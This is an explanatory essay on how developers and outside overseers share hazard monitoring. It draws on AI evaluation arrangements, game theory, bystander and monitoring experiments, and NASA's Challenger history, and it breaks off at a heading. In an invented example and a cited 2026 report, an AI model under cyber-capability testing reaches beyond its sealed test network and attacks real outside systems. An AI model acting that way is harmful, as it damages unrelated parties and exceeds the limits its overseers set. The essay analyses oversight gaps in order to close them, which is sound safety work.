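# Who watches for hazards when a developer and an outside overseer share the job

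## What does a developer watch for, and what does an outside overseer watch for?

Organisations that build dangerous machines are rarely the only ones checking them for hazards. A space agency supervises the contractor building its spacecraft, an aircraft maker needs approval from an aviation authority, and the companies that train the most capable AI models have begun to let outside testers examine those models. The *developer* is the organisation that designs or builds the system, including a contractor working for a government agency. An *overseer* is any outside party that checks the system. Sharing the work gives each side a chance to catch what the other misses, but it can also lead to accidents when each side leaves a hazard to the other.

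In an invented case, a company hires a testing firm to measure how good its new AI model is at breaking into computers. The firm builds a small network of dummy machines for the model to attack. The exercise is safe only if the network has no route to the internet. The company's engineers assume that the firm has checked this because it built the network, while the firm's engineers assume that the company has checked it because it wrote the security rules and runs the model. Nobody tries to reach an outside address from one of the dummy machines, which would take about a minute, and the model spends a weekend attacking whatever it can find.

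In 2026 a misunderstanding between the AI company Anthropic and a testing partner left a test network online, Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A similar accident happened in 1999, when the US Air Force lost a Milstar communications satellite because the launch rocket steered by wrong values on a software load tape. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that nobody had tested the software with the actual tape because each group involved in testing and assurance had assumed another group was doing it.

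### Hazards and the five tasks

A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to serious harm if nobody corrects it. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of hazard analysis, defines it more strictly as a system state that, together with worst-case surroundings, will lead to a loss. In the invented case, the loss is a break-in at an unrelated company. The hazard is a model with orders to attack and an open route to the internet, and the cause may be a single wrong line in the network settings. The hazard exists all weekend, even if the model never looks beyond the dummy machines and no loss follows.

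Distinguishing hazards from their causes matters when two organisations divide the watching, because people tend to look for broken components in their own part of the system. Leveson and Thomas collect cases in which every component worked but the system still failed. In one, a car-rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars parked on a ferry move in this way, so the device disabled the rental cars during the crossing, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived. Neither business would have found a fault by inspecting its own equipment.

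Watching for a hazard takes five tasks: collecting evidence, recognising the hazard in it, reporting it, deciding what to do, and acting and checking that the fix worked. On the test network, someone has to record the traffic. Someone has to notice that an address in the record lies outside the network and tell a person with the power to halt the test, who then decides whether to do so. Then someone has to cut the connection and check the fix by trying again to reach outside the network.

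Two parties can easily duplicate one of these tasks and leave another undone. Suppose the company and the testing firm both keep full records of the traffic, but neither has told anyone to read them while the test is running. The test looks well monitored, but nobody is checking the records for hazards. Leveson and Thomas describe related flaws that an analyst can find by diagramming who gives orders to whom and who receives what information. Information may reach people who can't act on it, such as a tester who sees an alarming result but has no power to halt anything. Or the people giving orders may lack the information they need to give safe ones.

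Such gaps are common at the boundaries between organisations. *Engineering a Safer World* describes an example from Leplat's study of an iron and steel plant. A signal that showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace broke and stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to repair it. Another researcher, Faverge, suggested that such trouble grows with the number of management levels between the workers and their nearest common manager. A company and an outside tester usually have no common manager.

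### What each side looks at, and the kinds of overseer

The developer's engineers watch the system itself. They see tests fail as they happen, and they know which part gave trouble last month and which repair they put off. An overseer spends much of its time on what the developer says about the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *verification*, which means confirming whether a specific claim is true, from *evaluation*, which means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or the organisation behind it. An overseer that only verifies relies on the developer's list of hazards. The testing firm could truthfully confirm that every machine on the company's list was a dummy without anyone asking what else the model could reach.

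No overseer looks at everything. In their 1993 study of the Space Shuttle's software, the National Academies judged an exhaustive review too costly and described outside checking as ranging from limited through focused to comprehensive. The overseer therefore chooses what to check, and the developer may not know what it left out. Under NASA's definition of independence, the team that checks a project's software chooses which segments to analyse and which techniques to use. This protects the team from the project's influence, but it also means that the project's engineers cannot count on a second look at any given segment.

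Overseers differ a good deal in what they can do once they find a hazard. *Stop authority* is the power to halt a launch, test, training run or release. The table gives the usual arrangement for each type, though individual countries and contracts depart from it.

| Overseer | What it sees | How often it looks | Who pays it | Stop authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer agency, such as a space agency buying a spacecraft | Designs, test records and reviews, as far as the contract grants access | Throughout development, mostly at set reviews | The public, through the agency's budget | Yes: it can refuse delivery or decline to launch |
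| Regulator, such as an aviation authority | What the law makes the developer submit, plus inspections | At approval, at intervals afterwards, and after accidents | Taxpayers or fees on the industry | Yes, by law |
| Delegated checker: a developer's employee who makes checks for the regulator | Nearly everything that colleagues see | Daily | The developer | Partial: can withhold an approval, while the regulator keeps the power to ground or ban |
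| Certifier, such as a product-testing laboratory | The product, measured against a written standard | Before sale, then at intervals | The developer, by fee | Indirect: can withhold a certificate, which matters if the law or buyers demand one |
| Financial-style auditor | Records, and samples of the evidence behind them | Usually once a year | The company under audit | No: can refuse a clean opinion |
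| AI evaluator | Mostly the model from outside; lately some internal material | Often once, shortly before release | No settled rule | None of its own |

The payment column simplifies how oversight is funded. NASA pays for its independent software checkers from a budget outside the development organisation, so that a project manager who dislikes their findings cannot cut their funding. But it also lets projects buy the checkers' services directly.

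AI evaluators are the newest kind, and their position is changing quickly. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) says they have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment. Until recently they often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, the evaluator Apollo Research wrote in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). By November 2026, OpenAI was promising its outside assessors some of the material its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks that evaluators take no payment that depends on their findings but would still let a developer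 pay for the evaluation itself.

AI evaluators have no power to halt the work. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group in Washington, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Of the five tasks, an evaluator can collect, recognise and report, while deciding and acting stay with the developer unless a contract or a law moves them.

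### Three meanings of "responsible"

People who argue after an accident about who was responsible often mean different things. They may mean the person whose job it was to do the task, such as trying the connection. They may mean the person answerable for the result, from whom a board, a minister or the public can demand an explanation, and whom they can remove if it is a poor one. Or they may mean the organisation that is legally liable, which a court can make pay. In the invented case, a technician at the testing firm might have the task, the company's head of safety might have to answer for the break-in, and a court might hold either organisation, both or neither liable.

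A 1994 military accident shows how differently people who share a job can understand who does what. American fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq while a radar aircraft was controlling the airspace. The radar aircraft's surveillance officer thought she had to track aircraft only south of the 36th parallel. The controller for the area north of that line thought she was tracking aircraft there too, so neither took responsibility for tracking them. The investigation identified 130 factors in the accident, Leveson writes, but only one person, the senior director on the radar aircraft, faced a court martial, and the court acquitted him.

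Each person becomes less answerable as more people share responsibility. Robert Francis QC led the public inquiry into failures at Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust. When he reported his findings, he called naming the responsible individuals a "futile exercise" because so many were accountable, according to *Organisations not individual people are to blame, says Francis* (Kmietowicz, 2013). He also feared that blame would lead to concealment. His point is about what to do after harm occurs, and it gives no reason to leave a task without a named owner beforehand. A named owner for the northern airspace might have been more useful than the court martial.

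### Who claims the duty

For any one task, each party either treats it as its own duty or does not, which allows four combinations.

Cases like the load tape and the blast-furnace signal arise when neither party claims the task. People seldom refuse the duty openly. Each makes an assumption about the other, often a sensible one, and nobody has reason to test it until something goes wrong.

When both parties claim a task, the result can be as bad as when neither does, even though the arrangement looks the safest. Each may check less carefully because it expects the other to catch whatever it misses. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each person to feel less obliged to act when others could act too. For example, the company might only glance at the network settings because it expects the testing firm to test them properly, while the firm only glances at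 them because it assumes the company has already gone through them. Both then record a completed check, though nobody has tried to reach an outside address. This is harder to spot than a task nobody claims, because a reviewer will find two signatures in the paperwork.

When two parties both claim a job, they can also give contradictory orders. In 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany after the onboard collision-avoidance system and the air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. One crew followed the system and the other followed the controller. If both had followed the same one, the aircraft would have missed each other. In a study of steelmaking that Leplat cites, 67 percent of the technical incidents that damaged property happened where units worked on the same thing, although such areas made up a small part of the plants' activity. The figure comes from one industry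 and does not separate incidents caused by misplaced trust from those caused by conflict or by the difficulty of the work in those areas.

If only the developer watches for hazards, the job falls to the people who know the system best but also have the most to lose from a delay. They typically fail by disregarding a hazard they don't believe in, or by playing down one they find. The overseer reads their reports but has no findings of its own to check them against.

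If only the overseer takes responsibility for watching for hazards, the developer may be tempted to treat a passed test as proof of safety and stop looking. But the overseer arrives late and sees only part of the system. An evaluator that receives only the finished model can't tell what it did during months of training and internal use, so if the developer left that question to the evaluator, no one will be able to answer it.

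### The case for a second party

Although sharing the job opens these gaps, the main argument against leaving all of it to the developer is that developers face commercial and time pressure. Brundage and colleagues write that AI developers are trying to improve their models, move fast and keep their market position while also judging whether those models are too risky to release, and safety teams come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a deadline. An overseer with no stake in the deadline can judge the evidence without that pressure.

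Outsiders also bring different assumptions. NASA reports in its software handbook that people with new tools and perspectives found serious problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station well into operations, even though the agency's best engineers had worked on them. Brundage and colleagues make the same case for AI, citing British and American government institutes that tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Outside review also adds credibility. Much of the evidence about an AI model is confidential, sometimes for good reasons, so users and insurers cannot inspect it themselves and have little reason to take the company's word.

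Both sources have an interest in whether outside checks are seen as useful. The NASA passage draws on the agency's own independent checking programme, and several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that sell or perform such assessments. Neither source counts how many of the hazards outsiders caught would have been caught by insiders anyway. Still, a developer fixed some problems before release because someone else found them, which is decent evidence that a second check has some value.

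The developer has a large advantage in knowledge. Brundage and colleagues concede that outside assessors often lack the access they need to assess risk. Documents do not fully make up for that, because an outsider has to know which ones to ask for. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), carried by Boise State Public Radio, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, on interviews with a company's employees: "They help you find your blind spots. They tell you what you're missing." She complained that OpenAI's new assessors would have too little of this contact with staff. In many cases the company can choose which staff they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). An overseer in that position depends on the developer to point out what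 the developer itself may have overlooked.

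## Why can two watchers catch less than one?

People usually justify adding a second watcher by multiplying the two watchers' miss rates. If each would miss one hazard in ten working alone, and they examine the same system without influencing each other, only one hazard in a hundred gets past both (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01).

Now suppose that each watcher takes less care because the other is there, and catches only 60 percent of hazards. Each misses 40 percent, so together they miss 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), while one careful watcher alone missed only 10 percent. The pair does worse than one careful watcher when each misses more than about 32 percent, since the square root of 0.10 is about 0.32.

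How much two watchers can relax without catching less than one depends on how good one would have been alone. If a lone watcher would catch 75 percent of hazards, a pair matches that when each catches 50 percent. If a lone watcher would catch 99 percent, each member of the pair must still catch 90 percent. Adding a second watcher is therefore most likely to make detection worse where the first was already excellent.

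### Beliefs that both watchers share

Two watchers can fail together even if neither ever relaxes. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when a single fault or false belief defeats two checks at once. In the invented case of the test network, the AI company and the testing firm might both work from a diagram that wrongly shows the outside connection as closed. Both would study it carefully and record that the network is sealed.

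Suppose such shared beliefs hide 5 percent of all hazards from both watchers. Each still catches 90 percent overall, so each misses another 5 percent through their own slips. The second watcher catches nearly all the hazards the first missed through a slip, but none of the shared 5 percent. Together they miss about 5.3 percent of hazards, instead of the 1 percent they would miss if their errors were independent. A third watcher who trusts the same diagram lowers the figure to just over 5.0 percent, and adding more such watchers can't bring it below 5.

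Shared beliefs that hide only one hazard in a hundred from both watchers nearly double the pair's misses, from 1 percent of hazards to 1.8 percent. They also leave less room for slack. If they hide 5 percent of hazards from both watchers, each has to catch about 73 percent, up from 68, for the pair to do as well as one watcher alone.

In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Don Norman gives the example of the DC-10 airliner. Its three redundant hydraulic lines all ran through one part of the fuselage, so an accident that destroyed that part cut all of them. When people do the checking, the shared weak point may be a document, a training course or test software that both sides use.

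### The volunteer's dilemma

Recognising a hazard is only one of the five tasks, and the later ones have drawbacks. Whoever reports a hazard may delay a release, annoy a client or look foolish if it turns out to be harmless. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this kind of situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985).

In the game, *n* people all notice the same problem. If at least one of them acts, everyone receives a benefit *b*; otherwise, nobody receives anything. Each person who acts gives up an amount *c*, which is smaller than *b*. A person who is alone will act, because *b − c* is better than nothing. With others around, each person would rather somebody else acted, but if everyone holds back, they all miss the benefit. Each person therefore does best by acting only if nobody else will.

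Suppose the people are all alike, cannot consult one another, and each hold back with the same probability *q*. Acting yields *b − c* for certain. Holding back yields *b* unless all *n − 1* others hold back too, which happens with probability *q*^(*n*−1). On average, then, holding back is worth *b* × (1 − *q*^(*n*−1)). People will only leave the choice to chance if both options are worth the same to them, so

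*b − c = b − b* × *q*^(*n*−1), which gives *q* = (*c/b*)^(1/(*n*−1)).

The chance that nobody acts is *q* multiplied by itself *n* times, or (*c/b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

When the burden of reporting a problem is a fifth of the benefit, one person alone reports it every time. With two people, each holds back 20 percent of the time, so nobody reports it 4 percent of the time. With three, each holds back about 45 percent of the time, and nobody reports it about 9 percent of the time. With ten, the problem goes unreported about 17 percent of the time, approaching 20 percent as the group grows. The size of the burden matters as much as the number of people. If it is half the benefit, two people both stay silent a quarter of the time.

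The players gain nothing by holding back, since each gets *b − c* on average, the same as they would get by always acting.

The game has other solutions, in which one known person always acts and the rest never do. Nobody has reason to change, because the person who acts knows that nobody else will, and the others get the full benefit without acting. The group deals with the problem every time, and only one person has to make the effort. There are as many of these solutions as there are people, and Diekmann (1993) notes that a group usually cannot reach one without coordination. Naming one owner for each hazard is one way to coordinate.

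The first solution gives a strange result when reporting is a greater burden for one party than for the other. In a game for two, each player has to stay silent just often enough to leave the other undecided about whether to report. Suppose the burden of reporting equals a tenth of the benefit for the overseer and half of it for the developer. The overseer then stays silent half of the time and the developer only one time in ten, so the party with the lighter burden reports less often. Real organisations probably don't behave this way, and the formula is better read as a warning about sharing a duty without discussing it than as a forecast of how often a given company will stay silent.

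Other versions of the game have different outcomes. In *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Weesie (1994) considered players who can observe each other, so each must decide how long to wait for somebody else to act. When a hazard worsens by the hour, this waiting does harm even if somebody eventually acts. In *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, Guha (2020) assumed that players dislike uncertain odds to some degree, and found that a large enough group then always deals with the problem because some of its members always volunteer. In a very small group, such as a developer and its overseer, an extra member can still reduce the chance that anyone volunteers.

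### Can extra guards make a nuclear plant less safe?

Engineers have good reason to like redundancy, because the opening multiplication holds for independent components working in parallel, as *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) explains. Unlike a pump, which runs the same whether or not the plant has a spare, people may work differently when they know they have a backup.

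After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials moved quickly to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that the extra guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce, and he gave three reasons.

One reason was common-cause failure. According to Navid Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires*, a simulation study of Sagan's argument, Sagan compared guards to aircraft engines. An extra engine helps if another one stops, but it can also catch fire, and a fire in one engine can destroy the whole aircraft. Similarly, every new guard might be working for the attackers. An outside tester can add danger too. In the invented case, the testing firm built the network, so by bringing in a second party, the company also created the route by which its model could escape.

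Sagan's second reason was shirking, meaning that guards rely on each other. His third was that managers who feel safer take more risks. Norman gives the examples of drivers who go faster once they have seat belts and operators who run a machine past its first limit because they expect a second one to catch any problem. The figures at the start of this section show how much extra risk would cancel the benefit of a second watcher. If the second watcher cuts the misses from 10 percent to 1, the developer would have to create ten times as many hazards. If shared beliefs keep the misses at 5.3 percent, it would take fewer than twice as many.

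Sagan illustrated shirking with numbers, and the Harvard nuclear-security researcher Matthew Bunn showed that the result depends heavily on them. According to Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Sagan started with a guard who is 75 percent effective alone and subtracted 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness each time another joined. Bunn instead had each new guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15 percent, or by 5 percent, of its current level. The table shows the effectiveness of the whole force under each rule.

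| Guards | 15 points off for each extra guard (Sagan) | 15 percent off (Bunn) | 5 percent off (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Two guards do better than one under every rule, including Sagan's. In his version, each of the two is 60 percent effective, as in the opening example, where the pair did worse than one watcher. Here the pair does better because his lone guard was only 75 percent effective. Shirking of this size is a poor argument against adding a first outside overseer unless the developer alone was already very good. It is a better argument against adding a fourth or fifth overseer.

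Bunn thought the multiplication more plausible because many sites employ large numbers of guards, which suggests that experienced managers don't expect each guard's effectiveness to collapse, though the managers could be wrong. He also described ways extra guards could make each guard more effective. Guards at some American plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. A larger force can also assign two people to every critical job, so that no single traitor can cause a catastrophe.

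Bunn pointed out that no public data showed how strong any of these effects were, and suggested collecting some from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already staged. Sagan later called the exchange more theoretical and said it had made them both see how little good empirical work existed on insider threats, according to a transcript of the Stanford panel *Insider Threats* (CISAC, 2017).

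Ghaffarzadegan's simulation separates Sagan's three reasons. Shirking alone wasted money but did not make the simulated plants less secure in the end, because managers kept hiring guards until the force was strong enough. With infiltration, security rose at first and then fell. Shirking made the fall worse because it led managers to hire more guards, any of whom might be an infiltrator. Greater risk-taking alone did not reverse the security gains, but it kept the plants close to the point where infiltration could reverse them. Security recovered when managers increased both the number of guards and their capacity to supervise them.

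Shirking looks harmless in Ghaffarzadegan's model partly because he assumed that no guard's effectiveness ever falls below 55 percent of normal. Even so, adding guards can weaken a site in his model. If a site needs ten guards, adding two more reduces their combined strength to that of about eight and a half attentive guards, and it takes more than seventeen to get back to the strength of ten. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) reached a similar conclusion with an economic model in which staff rely on one another's effort and a system with more redundancy can be less reliable. Neither model measures how much real people relax, which would take experiments.

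### What bystanders do

The best-known experiment on shared responsibility studied responses to an emergency rather than checking. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), participants overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Some believed that only they could hear it, while others believed that one or four other people, whom they could not see, were also listening. Participants who thought others were listening felt less personal responsibility and were slower to report the emergency.

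Intropsych's *Bystander apathy*, a page from an online psychology textbook, reports that 85 percent of people who thought they were the only listener responded, against 31 percent of those who thought four others could hear. These figures describe one person's behaviour, though people often cite them as proof that a crowd is dangerous. If five people hear the seizure and each independently responds with a probability of 31 percent, the chance that at least one responds is 84 percent (1 − 0.69⁵). The victim is therefore about as likely to get help from five listeners as from one, but it may arrive later.

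According to Lisanne van Rossum's 2019 entry for the Perpetrator Studies Network, Darley and Latané thought the participants who did nothing were, if anything, more emotional than those who reported the seizure, and suggested that they felt torn until the moment for acting had passed. Hiring conscientious people may therefore not be enough for good oversight, because an engineer can worry about a network setting all weekend and still not phone the other company.

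*The Bystander-Effect*, a 2011 review by Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, describes many later experiments in which people were also less likely to help when others were present. But when Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera footage of real conflicts in public places, they found that bystanders usually intervened.

Both findings can be true, since each person may be less likely to step in while somebody in the group is still quite likely to. People in a street can also see the fight and one another, so they know whether anyone has acted. The participants in the seizure experiment could not see the other listeners. Two organisations that share a hazard are often in the participants' position, because a developer's engineers may not know whether the overseer has raised a problem or even noticed it.

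### Two people checking one machine

Experiments on monitoring are closer to oversight, because the participants have a duty to check and the danger is that they check less thoroughly. Psychologists use the term *social loafing* for people's tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey asked 36 people, nearly all of them students, to run a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. Each had to order chemicals, exchange coolant and check an automatic system that diagnosed the state of the plant's reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, a participant had to open two sets of raw readings. The experimenters told some participants that they alone were responsible for the checks, and others that a partner at the next workstation was making the same checks and only the team's result would count. Partners could not talk or see each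 other's screens.

On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of 144 diagnoses, while those with a partner checked 85 each. Pairs covered 125 between them, counting every diagnosis that at least one partner checked. As the session went on, people working alone checked slightly more and people with partners checked slightly less.

The paper concludes that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person, because the difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant. That is a little too strong, since with so few participants a real gain of that size could easily fail the test. People alone checked 78 percent of the diagnoses, so a pair should break even when each member checks about 53 percent. The paired participants checked 59 percent each, and the pairs came out slightly ahead, as expected. The improvement was small and uncertain, though the two members together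 did a good deal more checking than one person alone.

The automatic system in that experiment never made a mistake, so the researchers could count checks but not failures caught. A later paper from the same line of research, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), measured both in two experiments and added a third group. Participants who shared the checking and expected only a team result made fewer checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and their teams did no better than one person. The third group also shared the checking but expected feedback on their own performance afterwards. They checked about as well as people working alone, and their teams benefited from the second person.

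In the opening example, a loss of 25 percent is about enough to make a second watcher useless. A watcher who catches 90 percent of hazards alone would catch 67.5 percent with a partner, just below the break-even point of 68 percent.

The benefit of expected feedback fits an older theory. Karau and Williams proposed in 1993 that people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their own effort to affect a result they value. *Lean back or lean in* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) summarizes later research, which found that people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when they see little value in the task, when a colleague performs well, and when their work duplicates someone else's. A second check of a competent developer's work can easily meet the last two conditions.

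Pairs can disappoint even when neither person loafs, because both may trust the same instrument. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested whether a second person would reduce errors made with automated equipment, such as missing a problem it fails to flag or following its wrong advice. Pairs did no better than individuals. Mosier and colleagues also found no clear advantage for teams in a 2001 study of aircrews, according to a 2016 paper by Cymek and colleagues. The 2000 experiment did not record how much each person checked, so it cannot show whether anyone relaxed. Two attentive people who trusted the same instrument would produce the same result, and promising them individual feedback might not help.

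### Checking work that somebody has already checked

In the chemical-plant experiments, both people checked at the same time. An overseer more often receives work that the developer has already inspected. The 2023 experiment tested this arrangement with a robot as the first inspector. Forty-two students searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. Some inspected the boards alone, while the others received boards on which a robot had already marked the defects it found. The robot correctly marked 91 of the 96 defects, and the five it missed were all in the last quarter of the session.

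People working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups uncovered nearly the whole surface of each board, took their time, and rated their own effort as high. The researchers suspect that those who followed the robot looked less attentively. A supervisor who measured the hours spent or the area inspected would not have noticed the problem.

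The human check was weaker than it could have been, but the two checks together probably caught more defects than either would have alone. In the last quarter, the robot and its human partner together missed an average of 1.7 of 24 defects, or about 7 percent. A person working alone who did as well on all 24 defects as on those five would have missed about 16 percent.

Laboratory studies may understate the problem, because participants know that somebody is watching them. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* reports this limitation and quotes one of the researchers, Linda Onnasch, who expects motivation to fall much more in long shifts of routine work with little feedback. The experiment lasted about 90 minutes, so it did not test her prediction.

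Many hospitals ask two nurses to verify a medicine before a patient receives it. A 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces medication errors or harm compared with a single check, according to Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024). Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) says the literature suggests a reduction of about 30 percent, but calls double checks a relatively weak measure. Even a 30 percent reduction is far smaller than multiplying the miss rates of two careful, independent checkers would predict. If the first nurse works as carefully as before, it means the second catches only three in ten of the errors that reach her, whereas an independent checker who caught 90 percent would cut errors by 90 percent.

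The way the second nurse checks may explain part of the shortfall. Human Reliability distinguishes an *independent* check, in which each person verifies the dose without hearing the other's answer, from a *primed* check, in which the first tells the second what to expect. A nurse who hears "that's five milligrams, isn't it?" is likely to see five milligrams, and so may miss a wrong dose.

McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, tested a similar difference directly. Working in pairs, 198 people looked for misrouted trains in a 32-minute simulation. Pairs who checked independently identified the trains more accurately than pairs who checked together. People were also more accurate when they only had to match one item against another than when they had to combine and analyse information. Most outside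 reviews of a complex system require analysis, so a second reviewer may add more there but will also find the job harder. The abstract reports no comparison with people working alone, so the experiment supports independent checks over joint ones but doesn't show that adding a second person helped.

Norman's larger example is the Genesis spacecraft, which crashed on its return to Earth, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. Norman suspects that nobody found the fault partly because there were so many reviewers, and each could count on the rest. He may be right, but a hundred careful reviewers would also miss an upside-down switch if they all compared it with the same wrong drawing. Using fewer reviewers would help if Norman is right, but it would make no difference if the drawing was wrong, and the remedy then would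 be to test the switch.

### From pairs of people to pairs of organisations

None of these experiments involved a company and its regulator. The participants were mostly strangers of equal standing who worked together for an hour or two, and nobody's business depended on the result. These differences could make the problem smaller or larger in organisations.

Contracts should reduce this problem. Two companies can write down who will test the network, which the paired students had no chance to do. This changes the volunteer's dilemma from one in which everyone guesses who will act to one in which a known party acts. But a contract only helps with hazards its drafters thought of, and a vague clause that makes both companies "jointly responsible for security" may recreate the problem.

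An organisation's name on a report also makes its contribution identifiable, much like the individual feedback that restored effort in the 2018 experiments. But those participants expected to learn how they had done right after the experiment. A testing firm may not learn for years that it missed something, and may never learn if no accident follows. Meanwhile, its client can see that the report arrived on time and was the right length.

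Budgets probably make the problem larger. Loafing in a laboratory saves a student a few seconds of effort, perhaps without the student noticing, whereas a company that skips a check saves staff time and money. A manager can defend the saving by pointing out that the other party already does the work. The company may then leave the check out of next year's plan, and even the most diligent engineer will have no time to run it.

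Fear of a lawsuit gives each party a reason to look carefully for hazards, but it may also make people reluctant to write down a suspicion that a court could later read. In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, liability raises the benefit of dealing with a hazard but can also leave whoever reports it worse off.

The findings about primed and shared information should carry over to organisations better than those about effort. People still do an organisation's review by reading documents, and an overseer who begins with the developer's conclusions is in much the same position as the second nurse. Paying the overseer more or threatening it with a lawsuit does not remove an error from the drawing that both sides use. An estimate of the loafing effect, such as 25 percent, comes from a particular task and group of participants, so it should not go into a safety calculation for a spacecraft or an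 AI model.

Joint financial audits are probably the nearest thing to a test with real organisations. In a joint audit, two accounting firms examine the same company's accounts, divide the work, review each other's part and sign one opinion. France requires this of companies that publish group accounts, and Denmark dropped a similar rule for listed companies in 2005. Unlike the laboratory pairs, the two firms have fees, reputations and legal liability at stake. But they have the same temptation to rely on each other, especially if one firm is much larger and the smaller one assumes the larger will find anything important.

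Research on joint audits has not settled whether two firms catch more errors than one, partly because nobody has a list of the errors that both firms missed. Researchers have to judge audit quality from indirect signs, such as unusual adjustments in the published accounts. Companies that hire two auditors also differ from those that hire one in size, ownership and the country whose rules they follow. Even a clear answer would apply only partly to a developer and its overseer, because joint auditors are both outsiders, while a developer is checking something it built.

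## What did NASA's accident investigations find about overseeing contractors?

After an accident, investigators can read the memos, meeting charts and sworn testimony of two organisations that had for years shared the job of watching for hazards. NASA's human spaceflight programme provides three such cases. The space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia* broke up in 1986 and 2003, each with seven people aboard, and Boeing's Starliner capsule had so much trouble on its first crewed flight in 2024 that it returned without its crew. In all three cases, contractors did much of the hands-on work and NASA oversaw them. Such investigations tend to make the warnings look more obvious than they were, because investigators already know which part failed and nobody compiles a similar record of the hazards that the same people caught.

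### Challenger: eight years of warnings

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift each shuttle off the pad. Morton Thiokol, a company with a plant in Utah, built the booster motors in segments, which crews stacked at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings at each *field joint*, where two segments met, kept the burning gas inside. The second ring was a backup in case the first leaked. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised Thiokol's work. On January 28, 1986, a field joint in Challenger's right booster failed, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch.

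Evidence against the joint dated from 1977, when Thiokol filled a motor case with water under pressure and found that the metal around the rings bent apart. Its designers had expected the gap to close. Thiokol reported the result to Marshall but did not think it was serious. Marshall's engineers disagreed, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the official inquiry of 1986. One of them, Leon Ray, said that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He drafted a memo in 1978 warning of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure, and a second memo followed a year later.

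Thiokol apparently never received either memo. Ray also showed the test data to two companies that made O-rings, and people at one of them suspected that the joint put too much demand on the ring. There is no record that anyone told Thiokol about this suspicion either. NASA, the overseer, recognised the hazard first and didn't share its strongest objections with the developer, which is the reverse of the usual worry that a developer will keep bad news from its overseer. The two organisations did argue about how far the joint opened, and they still hadn't settled the question when Challenger flew.

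In December 1982 Marshall stopped counting the second ring as a reliable backup and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could by itself destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials in Houston and Washington signed a waiver. Several people who handled the change testified that they still expected the second ring to work in all but extreme cases. Marshall and Thiokol both still relied on it, and most of their problem reports kept the old classification, which was still in Marshall's tracking system five weeks after the accident.

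Neither side had expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into one, but nobody raised this at the top-level review before the next flight. After more damage in 1984, engineers calculated that the worst possible erosion was 0.090 inches. A ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still held pressure in the laboratory, so they accepted the risk on a margin of about 5 percent. In April 1985, a ring in another joint, at the booster's nozzle, lost 0.171 inches, when the latest prediction had been 0.070 at most.

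One of the safety checks probably made the damage worse. Before a flight, technicians blew air between the two rings to confirm that they sealed. Putty in the joint could hide a leak at low pressure, so NASA and Thiokol raised the pressure. The stronger blast made holes in the putty that let jets of hot gas reach the rings. As the test pressure on the nozzle joints went from 50 pounds per square inch to 100 and then 200, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 percent to 56 and then 88 percent. Witnesses from both organisations testified that they had known the test could do this.

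### Who knew about the cold?

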